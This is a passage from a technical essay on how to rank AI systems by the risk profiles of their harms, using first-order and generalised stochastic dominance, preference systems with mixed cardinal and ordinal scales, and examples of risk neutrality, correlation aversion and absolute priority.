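Pairings of this kind are guaranteed only for some classes of utility functions. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) proves, as a converse of Strassen's theorem, that the class must be closed under minima. This means that taking the lower of two functions in the class at each outcome must give another function in the class. The class of all functions that respect the order of outcomes meets this condition. The class of sums of separate scores does not, because the lower of a privacy score and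 a safety score is generally not a sum of separate scores. Assuming that harms add up therefore produces more rankings, but a ranking no longer guarantees a pairing. For example, P and Q tie under that assumption, although no coupling makes P's outcome at least as good as Q's in every pair.

### Checking every upper set

There are soon too many upper sets to list. Two dimensions with four grades each have 70 upper sets, including the empty set and the full set. For five dimensions with five grades each, Schollmeyer and colleagues calculate that there are more than 10^114.

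Their method finds the worst violation without listing the sets. It gives every outcome a weight between 0 and 1, with the restriction that a better outcome never has a lower weight than a worse one. A linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem, then chooses the weights that maximise

the sum over all outcomes of weight × (Y's probability − X's probability).

Weights of 0 and 1 are always enough to reach the maximum, and the outcomes with weight 1 then form an upper set. X dominates Y exactly when the maximum is zero. Five dimensions with five grades each need only 3,125 weights, one for each outcome, and the evaluator can leave out outcomes that neither system produced. For two dimensions, Martin Range and Østerdal give a faster method whose running time grows in proportion to the number of outcomes.

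The linear programme also identifies the upper set with the largest violation, so an evaluator can see which standard blocks dominance. Schollmeyer and colleagues suggest that some upper sets may divide the outcomes in such a skewed way that subject knowledge would justify excluding them. It would be hard to justify excluding "at least one intact", the set that blocks P. It might be reasonable to exclude a more contrived set, like the regulator's standard that blocks R. But excluding a set also excludes the utility functions that depend on it, so the ranking no longer holds for everyone who accepts the order of outcomes.

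### Absolute priority and the limits of upper sets

Russell's other counterexamples need infinitely many outcomes. In "The Wrong Circles", Hell and Heaven each have uncountably many circles, all ranked from worst to best. One choice leads to Hell for certain and the other to Heaven, but both give each individual circle probability zero. For any given circle of Hell, the first choice is certain to lead to a better circle of Hell, and for any given circle of Heaven, the second choice is certain to lead to a worse circle of Heaven. The two choices therefore have the same chance of doing at least as well as any given circle, which is 1 for a circle of Hell and 0 for a circle of Heaven. As a result, the naive test ranks Heaven and Hell as tied, even though all the outcomes are comparable. The setwise test avoids this mistake because Heaven as a whole is an upper set.

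In "Love and Money", the setwise test fails too. Lexy cares about love and money, but for her any increase in love outweighs any amount of money. The amount of love in her life will be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever she does. She can pick up a $100 bill, and it is obviously better to take it.

Every non-empty upper set here consists of all outcomes with more love than some amount x, and possibly one or both of the outcomes with exactly x. Whether or not she takes the money, the chance of more love than x is 1 − x and the chance of exactly x is zero. Each upper set therefore has the same probability under both options, so the options tie on the setwise test.

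The coupling definition correctly ranks taking the money strictly above leaving it. Pairing equal amounts of love shows that taking the money dominates leaving it. For leaving it to dominate, each pair would need strictly more love on the side without the money, to make up for the missing $100. The average amount of love would then be higher on that side, but it is ½ on both.

Continuous amounts cause this failure only when combined with absolute priority. *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* (2026) states that the utility and coupling definitions are equivalent for a broad class of spaces in which limits preserve the order. This means that if each outcome in one convergent sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the first sequence's limit is at least as good as the second's. Comparing harms dimension by dimension has this property. Lexy's order lacks it,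 because slightly more love without the money is better than slightly less love with it, but when the difference in love shrinks to zero, the outcome with the money becomes better. The two definitions therefore agree for vectors of dollar losses and grades compared dimension by dimension, even when the losses vary continuously.

The failure does not occur with finite data, even when one harm has absolute priority. Suppose love comes in ten equally likely levels, and consider the upper set of outcomes at least as good as level 5 with the $100. Lexy has a .6 chance of reaching this set if she takes the money, since levels 5 to 10 all qualify, and a .5 chance if she leaves it, since only levels 6 to 10 do. With n equally likely levels, the difference between the two chances is 1/n, which disappears only in the continuous limit.

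The outcomes at least as good as x form an upper set, as do the outcomes strictly better than x, and the probability of x is the probability of the first set minus that of the second. Two profiles over finitely many outcomes are therefore identical if they give every upper set the same probability, so the setwise test cannot produce a tie between different profiles. For example, a buyer who gives lives absolute priority over money can safely use the test when the records count deaths in whole numbers.

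Measuring the higher-priority good very finely can still keep the lower-priority one from affecting comparisons in a sample. If Lexy could record her love to unlimited precision, no two records would match, so money would never decide a comparison. The setwise and coupling definitions would still agree about the sample, but she could not use either to show that taking the $100 is better unless she first rounded the amounts of love into levels.

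## Generalised stochastic dominance: using differences where they have meaning

First-order dominance over several harms uses only the order of outcomes on each dimension. Grades contain no other information, but differences between amounts of money are also meaningful, and first-order dominance ignores them. For example, it doesn't rank a certain loss of 10 against an even chance of losing 0 or 30, even though the gamble loses 15 on average, because the gamble is more likely to cost nothing but also more likely to cost more than 10.

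Generalised stochastic dominance (GSD) lets an evaluator use differences on the dimensions where they are meaningful, without assigning sizes to the differences between ordinal grades. The evaluator specifies which outcomes are better than others and which improvements are larger than others. GSD then ranks one system above another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function consistent with both sets of statements.

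### Preference systems

The structure that holds both sets of statements, a preference system, goes back to Jansen (2018), in *Some Contributions to Decision Making in Complex Information Settings with Imprecise Probabilities*. A later overview, Jansen (2025), in *Contributions to the Decision Theoretic Foundations of Machine Learning and Robust Statistics*, describes it as a tool for outcomes about which the evaluator has partial cardinal information. Jansen and colleagues define it as a triple [O, R₁, R₂]:

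- O is a non-empty set of outcomes. (They call this set A, but O avoids a clash with system A.)
- R₁ is a preorder on O. The pair (a, b) belongs to R₁ if a is at least as good as b.
- R₂ is a preorder on the pairs in R₁. It contains ((a, b), (c, d)) if having a instead of b is at least as large an improvement as having c instead of d.

Both relations may be incomplete. The outcomes lie on a nearly cardinal scale where R₂ ranks many improvements, and have only an order where it ranks few or none.

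A utility function u represents the system if it respects both relations:

u(a) ≥ u(b) whenever (a, b) is in R₁, and

u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) whenever ((a, b), (c, d)) is in R₂.

Equality must hold exactly when the relation also holds in reverse, so a strictly better outcome gets a strictly higher utility.

For the four grades of harm, for example, R₁ gives the order from none to grave. If the assessors also agree that each step up in harm is larger than the step below it, R₂ ranks "serious instead of grave" above "minor instead of serious", and that above "none instead of minor". This partial knowledge is enough to settle the comparison of systems A and C. If the harm scores are 0, m, s and g, then s + g must exceed 5m, so A ranks above C.

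Some sets of statements contradict each other. An assessor might say that avoiding a minor harm is a larger improvement than avoiding a serious one, while also ranking serious harm as worse than minor. No utility function can satisfy both. Jansen and colleagues call a preference system consistent if it has at least one representation, and they define GSD only for consistent systems:

X dominates Y if E u(X) ≥ E u(Y) for every representation u,

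provided that these expectations exist. Without the consistency requirement, a contradictory system would make every option dominate every other, since there would be no utility function left to object.

If O contains a best and a worst outcome, we only need to check the representations that give the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, because rescaling a utility function never changes which of two options has the higher expected utility.

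On this 0-to-1 scale, an evaluator can also require strict improvements to have a minimum size. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, a 2022 paper on ranking machine-learning methods, includes this threshold, δ, in its definition of GSD. Blocher (2025), in *Contributions to Statistical Methods for Non-standard Data*, gives the example of a reader deciding whether to go on with a dissertation that is equally likely to be of low, medium or high quality. Stopping has a certain utility of t, and going on has a utility of v₁, v₂ or v₃, where v₁ < t < v₂ < v₃. The two choices are incomparable if only this order is known. But if any two of the four utilities must differ by more than 0.2, going on dominates, because the possible gains, v₂ − t and v₃ − t, add up to more than 0.6, while the possible loss, t − v₁, is less than 0.6.

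A threshold does not help rank A and C. With g set to 1, s + g can be greater or less than 5m for any threshold below a third. At exactly a third, the grades must be evenly spaced and the two systems tie. Knowing that the steps between grades grow is more useful here than knowing that each step has a minimum size.

### From first-order dominance to the expectation order

If R₂ relates each improvement only to itself, it contains no information. Every strictly increasing function is then a representation, and GSD becomes first-order dominance. The usual definition of first-order dominance also allows functions that give a better and a worse outcome the same utility. This makes no difference when there are finitely many outcomes, because strictly increasing functions can approximate any such function as closely as we like.

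At the other extreme, R₂ ranks every improvement on the number line by its size. Any two representations then differ only by a positive factor and a constant, which follows from a classical theorem of measurement theory that Jansen and colleagues use in the proofs in their supplement. These differences don't affect the ranking, so GSD becomes the expectation order. In *Decision Making under Weakly Structured Information*, Jansen and Rodemann (2026) make this kind of utility function one of the two defining assumptions of classical decision theory. They also recall that obtaining one under von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires a ranking of all simple lotteries over the outcomes that obeys three axioms, and GSD is for evaluators who can't provide such a ranking.

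A complete ranking of improvements produces the expectation order only if the set of outcomes is also rich enough. With only three possible losses, 0, 10 and 30, R₂ ranks saving 20 above saving 10, but nothing makes it exactly twice as good. Utilities of 1, 0.55 and 0 for these losses therefore fit the system, as do the proportional utilities of 1, 0.67 and 0.

GSD cannot rank a certain loss of 10 against a gamble that loses nothing with probability 0.6 and 30 with probability 0.4, although the average losses are 10 and 12. The gamble's expected utility is 0.6 under both sets of utilities, which is higher than the utility of the certain loss under the first set and lower under the second. If a loss of 20 is added to the set of outcomes, the certain loss dominates, even if neither option ever produces a loss of 20. This is because R₂ then treats the three steps of 10 as equal, which leaves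 only the proportional utilities.

Second-order dominance also fits the definition, with a different R₂ that ranks one gain of money above another whenever the first gain is at least as large and starts from the same or a lower amount. The representations are then the increasing, strictly concave functions, which rank two options in the same way as the full class of risk-averse functions. GSD is therefore a general method for building rankings from whatever the evaluator knows about differences.

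### Some dimensions cardinal, others ordinal

Economists who study poverty, like assessors of AI harms, work with both ordinal and cardinal scales. Jansen and colleagues use a German survey that records income as a number, health on six ordered levels and education on eight. They want to compare groups of people without constructing a poverty index, which would need a weight for each dimension and a number for each level.

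For outcomes of this kind, they propose a standard preference system. Each outcome x is a vector of r numbers. The first z dimensions are cardinal and the rest are ordinal, and higher numbers are better throughout, so a loss of 10 enters as −10. The two relations are

R₁ = {(x, y): x_j ≥ y_j for every j ≤ r}

R₂ = {((x, y), (x′, y′)): x_j − y_j ≥ x′_j − y′_j for every j ≤ z, and x_j ≥ x′_j ≥ y′_j ≥ y_j for every j > z},

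where both (x, y) and (x′, y′) must belong to R₁.

R₁ is the dimension-by-dimension comparison used for first-order dominance over several harms. R₂ ranks one improvement above another if the first is at least as large on every cardinal dimension and, on every ordinal dimension, starts no higher and ends no lower, so that its range of grades contains the other's.

For example, suppose one change saves 20 and turns a serious harm into none, while another saves 10 and turns a minor harm into none. R₂ ranks the first change as the larger improvement, because it saves more money and its range of grades contains the other's. If the second change saved 30, R₂ wouldn't rank the two. R₂ also can't rank a change from minor to none against a change from serious to minor, whatever the amounts of money involved, because neither range of grades contains the other.

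The condition on grades adds nothing to what their order implies, because any increasing function already gives a change from serious to none at least as much value as a change from minor to none. Jansen and colleagues use this fact to prove that with no cardinal dimensions, their R₂ leaves every strictly increasing function admissible, so GSD is again first-order dominance.

### Which utility functions remain

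Together, the conditions on money and grades determine most of the form of the utility function, though they look mild separately. Each outcome is written as (c, g), where c lists the cardinal amounts and g lists the grades. The argument has four steps.

1. Take two lists of grades, g and h, with g at least as good as h on every dimension. Compare the change from (c, h) to (c, g) with the change from (c′, h) to (c′, g). Neither change involves any money, and both cover the same range of grades. R₂ therefore ranks each at least as high as the other, and every representation must satisfy

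 u(c, g) − u(c, h) = u(c′, g) − u(c′, h).

 An improvement in grade has the same value at every level of money.

2. If g is better than h on one ordinal dimension and worse on another, let k combine the better grade from each. Step 1 applies to the change from g to k and to the change from h to k. Subtracting one from the other shows that the difference between g and h doesn't depend on c either. The utility function therefore splits into two parts, u(c, g) = f(c) + φ(g).

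3. Keep the grades fixed and add the same non-negative amounts d to two different starting points, c and c′. R₂ ranks these changes as equal, so f(c + d) − f(c) = f(c′ + d) − f(c′). The value of d doesn't depend on the starting point, which makes twice the amount worth twice as much and half the amount half as much. Because more is always better, no amounts in between can break the pattern, and f is linear.

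4. R₁ requires a strictly better outcome to have a strictly higher utility. The weight on each cardinal dimension is therefore positive, and φ is strictly increasing.

Apart from a constant, which has no effect on the ranking, every representation has the form

u(c, g) = α₁c₁ + … + α_z c_z + φ(g), with every α_j > 0 and φ strictly increasing.

Conversely, every function of this form is a representation. A change that is at least as large on each cardinal dimension adds at least as much to the weighted sum, and a change that covers a wider range of grades adds at least as much to φ. Equality holds only when the amounts and the grades all match.

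The function φ can combine the ordinal dimensions in any way that respects their order. The form is additive between money and grades, and between cardinal dimensions, but it need not be additive between different grades.

### A test in two parts

Once the utility has this form, the dominance test becomes short. Let X_j be the amount that X produces on cardinal dimension j and G_X its list of grades, and likewise for Y. Then

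E u(X) − E u(Y) = Σ α_j (E X_j − E Y_j) + E φ(G_X) − E φ(G_Y).

X therefore GSD-dominates Y exactly when

- X has at least as good an average as Y on every cardinal dimension, and
- the grades of X first-order dominate the grades of Y, with all ordinal dimensions taken jointly.

If both conditions hold, no term in the sum is negative. If X has a worse average on some cardinal dimension, an evaluator can give that dimension enough weight to outweigh the other terms. If the grades fail first-order dominance, some increasing φ gives X the lower average, and multiplying φ by a large enough number makes that difference outweigh the other terms. Garces Arias and colleagues use the same R₂ but also admit functions that satisfy the inequalities only weakly, so a weight can be zero. The test stays the same, because a weight of zero is the limit of ever smaller positive weights.

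The word "jointly" matters when there are several ordinal dimensions. Systems P and Q differ only in whether their privacy and safety failures coincide, and they remain incomparable under GSD no matter how much money either one saves.

When there are several cardinal dimensions, their averages are compared separately. If a system's failures cause users to lose both money and working hours, the dominating system must have averages at least as good on both, because R₂ compares dollars with dollars and hours with hours but contains no exchange rate between them.

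GSD guarantees a coupling in which the dominating system's grade is at least as good in every pair. Its monetary loss only has to be no greater on average, so it may lose more money in many of the pairs. The result also doesn't depend on which uses the losses fall in, so the test can't detect that a system's largest losses coincide with its gravest harms. This is a defect if the two make each other worse.

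The derivation works only if the set of outcomes is rich enough to allow the comparisons in steps 1 to 3. If an evaluator includes only the outcomes observed in a sample, some of these comparisons may be missing, and GSD may not rank a pair that the two-part test would rank. This happened with the three losses of 0, 10 and 30.

### Comparison with the published propositions

Proposition 7 of Jansen and colleagues can serve as a check on the derivation. It shows that a GSD-dominating system has at least as good an average on each cardinal dimension and first-order dominates on each ordinal dimension. Both follow from the two-part test, since joint dominance implies dominance on each dimension. Conversely, these conditions are sufficient for GSD-dominance if the dimensions of X are mutually independent and so are those of Y. This also agrees with the two-part test, because independent grades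 that dominate separately dominate jointly.

The additive form gives a stronger result than the proposition, however. With only one ordinal dimension, the separate conditions are the whole test, so the converse doesn't require independence. With more than one, the converse depends only on how the grades are related to each other, and money may depend on the grades in any way.

Proposition 8 describes the representations when there is one cardinal dimension. For fixed grades, utility is linear and increasing in money, and for a fixed amount of money it is strictly increasing in the grades. Together, these conditions make the value of a dollar the same at every grade. If utility rose faster with money at one grade than at a better or worse one, the two straight lines would cross, and on one side of the crossing the worse grade would have the higher utility. Jansen and colleagues use this argument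 in their supplement to prove that the slopes are equal, which gives the additive form.

The difficulty is Remark 1 in the paper, which gives a counterexample to the converse when independence is not assumed. The counterexample has one cardinal and one ordinal dimension and uses the distributions of systems M and N, with higher numbers now better. Each number is 1 or 2 with equal chance, and the two numbers always match in M but are independent in N. The utility function u(x, y) = xy averages 10/4 for M and 9/4 for N, and the conclusion drawn there is that GSD cannot treat the two as tied.

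But the printed R₂ appears to exclude this function. Raising the grade from 1 to 2 increases xy by 2 − 1 = 1 when the amount of money is 1, and by 4 − 2 = 2 when the amount is 2. In both cases the money stays fixed and the grade goes from 1 to 2, so R₂ requires the two increases to be equal. The function also conflicts with R₁ on the full number line, since xy falls as x rises when y is negative. Restricting both dimensions to positive numbers removes the conflict with R₁ but not the one with R₂.

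With any function that R₂ does admit, M and N have the same expected utility:

1.5α + ½φ(1) + ½φ(2).

So under the definitions as printed, M and N are incomparable when both dimensions are ordinal but tie when one dimension is made cardinal. On positive numbers, xy does have the two properties listed in Proposition 8, which may explain why it appears in the remark. The proofs in the supplement do not correct it.

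The remark's general point still holds, as another example shows. Both dimensions of M and N stay ordinal, and a third, cardinal dimension is added on which every outcome has the same loss. The two systems then tie on each dimension separately, but their grades are jointly incomparable, so neither GSD-dominates the other. To keep xy as an admissible function, one could instead weaken R₂ so that it compares amounts of money only at one fixed list of grades. The resulting order would reflect whether losses and grave harms coincide, but it would rank fewer pairs.

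### A loss and a grade

Systems A and B show how the test works on mixed harms. System A has first-order dominance over B on grades alone. Suppose that each use of A also costs its user 10, while each use of B costs 0 or 30 with equal probability, independently of the grade of harm.

First-order dominance can no longer rank A and B. The outcomes that cost nothing, whatever their grade, form an upper set. B's outcome is in this set in half its uses, and A's never is. The outcomes that cost at most 10 form another upper set, which always contains A's outcome but contains B's only half the time. Each system is ahead on one set, so neither dominates, although A has better grades and a lower average cost.

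GSD ranks A first. A's average loss is 10 and B's is 15, and A's grades first-order dominate B's. With α for the value of one unit of money, and m and s for the harm scores of the minor and serious grades, A's expected utility exceeds B's by

5α + 0.01m + 0.01s,

where the last two terms are the difference in average harm score. The sum is positive for every admissible choice of the three numbers. The independence of B's losses from its grades plays no part in this. The verdict would be the same if all of B's harmful uses also cost 30.

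If A's certain loss rises to 16, its advantage becomes

−α + 0.01m + 0.01s.

This is positive if m + s is greater than 100α and negative if it is less, so GSD ranks neither system above the other. Over 100 uses, A now costs 100 more than B on average, and its total harm score is lower by m + s. Whether that reduction is worth 100 depends on an exchange rate between money and grades, which neither R₁ nor R₂ contains.

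A dominates B until A's loss passes 15. At exactly 15, the average losses are equal and A still ranks strictly first because of its grades. Above 15, neither system dominates, but an evaluator who has settled on a rate of exchange between grades and money can work out how much more to pay for A. If m + s is worth 250 units of money, for example, A remains the better choice up to a guaranteed loss of 17.5. B never dominates A, even if A costs thousands per use, because GSD always allows for some evaluator who cares enough about the grades to pay that much.

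## What the generalised order assumes about risk and trade-offs

The standard R₂ for mixed scales allows only utility functions that add a weighted sum of the cardinal amounts to a score for the grades, so GSD can produce a tie, or even a strict ranking, that someone who values harms in another way has good reason to reject.

### How many people, and how badly

Suppose an assessor records how many people each failure of a system harms, and how severely. Two systems, S and T (a new S, unrelated to the earlier one), fail in these ways:

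| System | Half of all failures | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| S | 1,000 people gravely harmed | 10 people slightly harmed |
| T | 1,000 people slightly harmed | 10 people gravely harmed |

Both systems harm 505 people on average, and half the failures of each are grave. Each therefore passes the two-part test against the other, and GSD ranks them as tied. But they differ on an obvious measure, the number of people harmed multiplied by the severity. If a slight harm counts as 1 and a grave harm as 10, S's average total is 5,005 and T's is 550. S is worse on this measure whenever a grave harm scores higher than a slight one, because with scores of g and m per person, its average total is higher by 495(g − m).

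The difference in expected utility shows how GSD arrives at a tie:

E u(T) − E u(S) = ½[u(1000, slight) − u(1000, grave)] − ½[u(10, slight) − u(10, grave)].

The first bracket is the value of making a harm slight instead of grave when it affects 1,000 people, and the second is the value of the same change when it affects 10. R₂ requires these values to be equal because both changes leave the number of people fixed and cover the same range of grades. This is unreasonable if the grade describes what happens to each person, but more reasonable if it describes a separate harm. For example, the number might count people who lose a service for a day, while the grade rates an unrelated leak of trade secrets.

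Economists call a preference for T over S correlation aversion. *A Good Sign for Multivariate Risk Taking* (Eeckhoudt, Rey and Schlesinger, 2006) defines it using wealth and health. A correlation-averse person would rather face an even chance of losing some wealth or losing some health than an even chance of losing both or neither. For smooth utility functions, the paper shows that this is equivalent to a cross derivative that is never positive, which means extra wealth is never worth more to a healthier person. The cross derivative of an additive utility function is always zero, so every evaluator included in GSD is indifferent between T and S.

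*A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) states this indifference as an axiom, Correlation Neglect: only the marginal distributions matter. GSD imposes it between the cardinal amounts and the grades. It is the same assumption as additivity. Someone who is indifferent in every choice of this kind must have

u(x, g) + u(x′, g′) = u(x, g′) + u(x′, g),

and holding x′ and g′ fixed makes u(x, g) a function of x plus a function of g. *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* remarks that most procedures for rating people and products depend on such independence, often implicitly. GSD has the advantage that anyone can read the assumption in R₂.

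Setting the cross derivative to zero is still a substantive assumption, however. Eeckhoudt, Rey and Schlesinger give reasons for either sign. A sick person may get more out of money because it buys a better quality of life, or less because illness leaves less chance to enjoy it. They also cite two studies by the economists Viscusi and Evans on workplace injuries. One found evidence of a positive cross derivative, and the other, limited to minor injuries, found that it was almost always negative.

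The evaluator can solve this problem for S and T by replacing the number and grade with two cardinal measures, the number of people harmed at all and the number harmed gravely. Each system still harms 505 people on average, but S gravely harms an average of 500 and T only 5, so GSD now ranks T strictly first. This requires a grade for every person, and an assessor who graded only whole incidents won't have those grades.

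### A certain loss and a rare disaster

GSD is risk-neutral on cardinal dimensions. Suppose one system costs its user $100 in every use, while another costs nothing in 9,999 uses out of 10,000 and $1,000,000 in the remaining one. If their grades are the same, they tie under GSD, because both cost $100 on average.

If the certain cost rises to $101, GSD ranks the system that occasionally causes a million-dollar loss strictly higher. A user with $50,000 in savings would pay the extra dollar to avoid that risk. First-order dominance doesn't rank the two systems before or after the increase, so GSD's ranking depends entirely on R₂, under which the last dollar of such a loss is no worse than the first.

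One defence of risk neutrality is that an operator with many users faces a fairly predictable total cost. Over 10 million independent uses, the second system causes about 1,000 disasters, and its expected total cost is $1 billion with a standard deviation of about $32 million. The philosopher Christian Tarsney reviews such arguments in *Exceeding Expectations* (2020) and reports a general consensus that they fail as a foundation for maximising expected value. The standard versions assume an infinite series of independent gambles, which no one faces.

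Ten million uses may be enough to make an operator's total loss predictable, but that doesn't help the 1,000 people who lose $1,000,000 each unless somebody compensates them, as an insurer does. The uses may also not be independent. If the disasters all come from a single fault that affects every user at once, the operator faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $10 trillion. The average is unchanged, so GSD gives the system the same rank.

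### Measured differences and valued differences

Calling an indicator "cardinal" conflates two claims. One is that we can measure its differences, so that a loss of $300 exceeds a loss of $200 by as much as $200 exceeds $100. The other is that equal differences matter equally. Accounting records establish the first claim but are not evidence for the second.

*Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2017) presents R₂, the second relation of a preference system, as partial information about the strength of an agent's preferences. The standard R₂ for mixed scales uses measured differences instead. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* does the same when it treats a larger gap on the metric criteria as a stronger form of dominance.

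Even if equal differences matter equally, risk neutrality doesn't follow. Tarsney imagines someone who cares only about saving lives, prefers saving more to saving fewer, and values every life the same. Suppose also that the value of saving n lives increases linearly with n. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms still require only that this person maximise the expectation of some increasing function of lives saved, and that function can curve as sharply as they like. So they may choose to save one life for certain over an even chance of saving ten. Tarsney finds this too permissive, since the axioms also don't require preferring a .5 probability of saving 1,000 lives to a .51 probability of saving 10. His objection is a reason to look for a further principle about risk, which the number scale does not provide.

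GSD combines these claims because the same function u represents the differences in R₂ and supplies the numbers to average. An evaluator who enters the steps from $100 to $200 and from $200 to $300 as equal therefore treats losing $200 for certain as exactly as bad as an even chance of losing $100 or $300. The evaluator can ask the people affected whether they agree. If they don't, the two steps should not be equal in R₂, however accurately the losses can be measured.

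Risk neutrality does not extend to the grades. Baccelli, Schollmeyer and Jansen point out in *Risk Aversion over Finite Domains* (2021) that a list of health conditions has no mean, so risk aversion cannot be defined there as preferring the mean to the gamble. They define only what makes one person more risk-averse than another, using pairs of options whose distribution functions cross once. Systems A and C are such a pair, and C is the riskier. GSD leaves them unranked, so it does not determine how much risk to accept between grades.

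### Comparing differences only within a grade

To avoid the tie between S and T, we remove from R₂ the statements that produced it. If R₂ compares two reductions in the number of people harmed only when both occur at the same grade, nothing links the value of a reduction at one grade to its value at another.

Let x be the number of people harmed, from 0 up to a limit M, and let H(x, g) be the harm score, which is the utility with its sign reversed. At each grade H is still a straight line in x, but the slope may now vary from grade to grade. A straight line is fixed by its two ends:

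H(x, g) = (1 − x/M)·H(0, g) + (x/M)·H(M, g).

The right-hand side is also the expected score of a lottery that, at the same grade, harms M people with probability x/M and nobody otherwise. We can therefore replace every x with its lottery without changing any system's expected harm. This leaves only the corners, which are the outcomes (0, g) and (M, g) for each grade g. H can take any values at the corners that respect the order of outcomes, and the straight lines between them then respect it too. All admissible functions therefore agree on which of two systems is better exactly when one first-order dominates the other on the corners.

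For S and T, let M be 1,000, so a failure that harms 10 people becomes a 1 per cent chance of harming 1,000. Four sets of bad outcomes need checking.

| Chance of | S | T |
|---|---|---|
| M people harmed, at either grade | .505 | .505 |
| Grave harm, to any number | .5 | .5 |
| Grave harm and M people | .5 | .005 |
| Grave harm or M people | .505 | 1 |

S and T tie on the first two rows, which are the old two-part test. S does worse in the third row and T in the fourth, so they are now incomparable. With four grades, there are eight corners and 15 upper sets, few enough to check by hand.

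This variant never ranks one system above another when both have the same average and the same distribution of grades. To dominate, a system must cause no more expected harm than the other, counted in people, at every grade. Because the totals are equal, this can happen only if the two systems match at every grade, in which case they tie.

The within-grade variant also gives up rankings that seem sound. GSD ranked system A, which costs 10 per use, above system B, which costs 0 or 30, no matter how B's costs were matched with its harm grades. Under the variant, A no longer dominates if all of B's harmful uses cost nothing, because the variant allows for someone who minds losing money so much more when they are also harmed that they would choose B.

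Leaving S and T unranked is still unsatisfying, because only someone who thinks each further victim matters less when the harm is grave than when it is slight could prefer S. Few people would defend that view. An evaluator who rejects it can encode this in R₂ by ranking sparing one more person from grave harm above sparing one more from slight harm. The test then no longer includes the fourth row of the table, and T strictly dominates S. For money and health, where the sign of the cross derivative is uncertain, the evaluator can leave out such a ranking and accept that some pairs stay incomparable.

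The limit M needs a justification too. If M is 1,000,000, T's chance in the fourth row exceeds S's by only .000495, but that is enough to block dominance. With no upper limit, this obstacle disappears and T strictly dominates S, because the slope for grave harm must be at least as large as the slope for slight harm. If it were smaller, the line for grave harm would eventually fall below the line for slight harm, but grave harm must be worse for any number of people.

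If x could also fall without limit, as a balance of gains and losses might, the lines would have to be parallel, and S and T would tie again. Fishburn and Keeney (1975), in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, found the same pattern in three families of utility functions. When utility is unbounded above and below, either some preferences reverse or the additive form holds.

So under the same R₂, S and T can be incomparable, T can rank first, or the two can tie, depending only on which outcomes the evaluator counts as possible. When a scale counts people, the sensible limit is the number of people the system could reach, and the evaluator should set it before looking at the results.

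### Putting risk aversion into R₂

An evaluator who rejects risk neutrality can drop the assumption that equal savings are equally valuable and assume only that one saving is worth at least as much as another if it is at least as large and starts from at least as large a loss. The admissible utility functions are then concave in money. If utility is still the sum of a money term and a grade term, the grade half of the two-part test does not change. The money half compares the expected amount by which losses exceed t, for every threshold t, rather than the average loss, as in second-order dominance for harms.

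The certain loss of $100 has an expected excess of 100 − t up to t = 100 and zero beyond. For the rare disaster, the expected excess is

(1,000,000 − t)/10,000 = 100 − t/10,000.

The two systems have the same expected excess at t = 0, and the certain loss has the lower one at every threshold between $0 and $1,000,000, so it strictly dominates. If the certain loss is $101, neither system dominates, because the certain loss has the larger average but the smaller expected excess over every threshold from just above $1 up to $1,000,000. How much more than $100 a person should pay for safety depends on how sharply their harm score curves. Someone who scores harm as the square of the loss would pay up to $10,000.

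*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) builds this kind of caution into comparisons of language models. It measures how far each model is from dominating the others, at first or second order. Some evaluators may want to rule out extreme risk-seeking without requiring aversion to every risk. *Dynamic stochastic multi-attribute group decision-making based on fractional-order stochastic dominance criteria* (2026) calls the jump from all increasing utility functions to only the concave ones coarse, and uses orders between the two.

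Concavity in money alone does not make GSD sensitive to which state carries a monetary risk. Eeckhoudt and colleagues call a person cross-prudent in health if they would rather bear a monetary risk in a healthy state than in an equally likely unhealthy one. A person with an additive utility function is indifferent here too, however concave the function is in money. To include cross-prudent evaluators, R₂ would have to compare savings only within a grade and also allow savings to matter more at larger losses. GSD would then rank fewer systems than with either change alone.

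### Losses without a finite average

Because the standard R₂ averages the cardinal amounts, it needs those averages to exist. Suppose that a system's loss, in thousands of dollars, exceeds x with probability 1/x for every x of at least 1. Counting losses only up to a cap K, the average is

1 + ln K,

which grows without limit as K increases. Jansen and colleagues define GSD only for risk profiles that give every admissible utility function a finite expectation, so this system drops out of the comparison. It does so even against a second system whose losses follow the same distribution with every amount doubled. First-order dominance has no trouble with that pair, because it can restrict itself to bounded utility functions, and it ranks the first system ahead. Tarsney discusses similar failures of expected value, such as the St Petersburg game, whose expected payoff is infinite, and the Pasadena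 game, whose expected payoff is undefined. He counts it in favour of stochastic dominance that it avoids them.

Real losses have a limit, but the ranking may depend on what it is. If no loss can exceed $1 billion, the heavy-tailed system loses $14,800 on average, and GSD ranks it above a system that is certain to lose $20,000. If the limit is $1 trillion, its average loss is $21,700 and GSD ranks it below. The evaluator therefore has to know the largest possible loss, but will have almost no data on it. The average of a finite sample is always finite, so the problem would not show up in the records.

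A weaker R₂ helps here as well. It could compare differences only among losses up to $1 million and use only the order of losses above that. If the evaluator also names a worst possible outcome, every utility function is bounded and every expectation exists. With each loss capped at $1 million, the heavy-tailed system loses $7,900 on average, and it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing more than $1 million. Whether that is better than losing $20,000 for certain depends on how bad the losses above $1 million are. R₂ no longer includes that information, so the two systems are incomparable.

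### Harms with absolute priority

Some people hold that no saving of money could justify any increase in a grave harm. If both the harm and the money vary continuously, no real-valued utility function can represent this view. At each level of harm, saving more money must have a higher utility than saving less, which leaves a gap between the two utilities. The gaps for different levels of harm can't overlap, because any outcome with less harm has a higher utility than any outcome with more. Each gap must therefore contain a different rational number, but there are more levels of harm than rational numbers.

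Russell connects such cases with a property called separability. The real numbers have a countable subset, such as the fractions, with a member between any two distinct numbers, and not every ordering of values has a counterpart. A preference system whose R₁ gave one continuous harm absolute priority over another would have no representation, so GSD would not be defined for it. (The setwise test is defined for such an order but can miss an obvious improvement, as in Russell's "Love and Money".)

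With finitely many outcomes a utility function does exist, but it represents the priority only when the outcomes are certain. Suppose avoiding a grave harm is worth ten times the largest possible saving. Lowering the chance of grave harm by 1 in 1,000 is then worth a hundredth of that saving, so a system that saves more than this on average ranks above one that lowers the chance of harm. Only an infinite weight on grave harm would prevent this. But as Tarsney notes, two options that both carry some chance of an infinite loss, and none of an infinite gain, have the same expectation, even if the chance is far greater for one of them.

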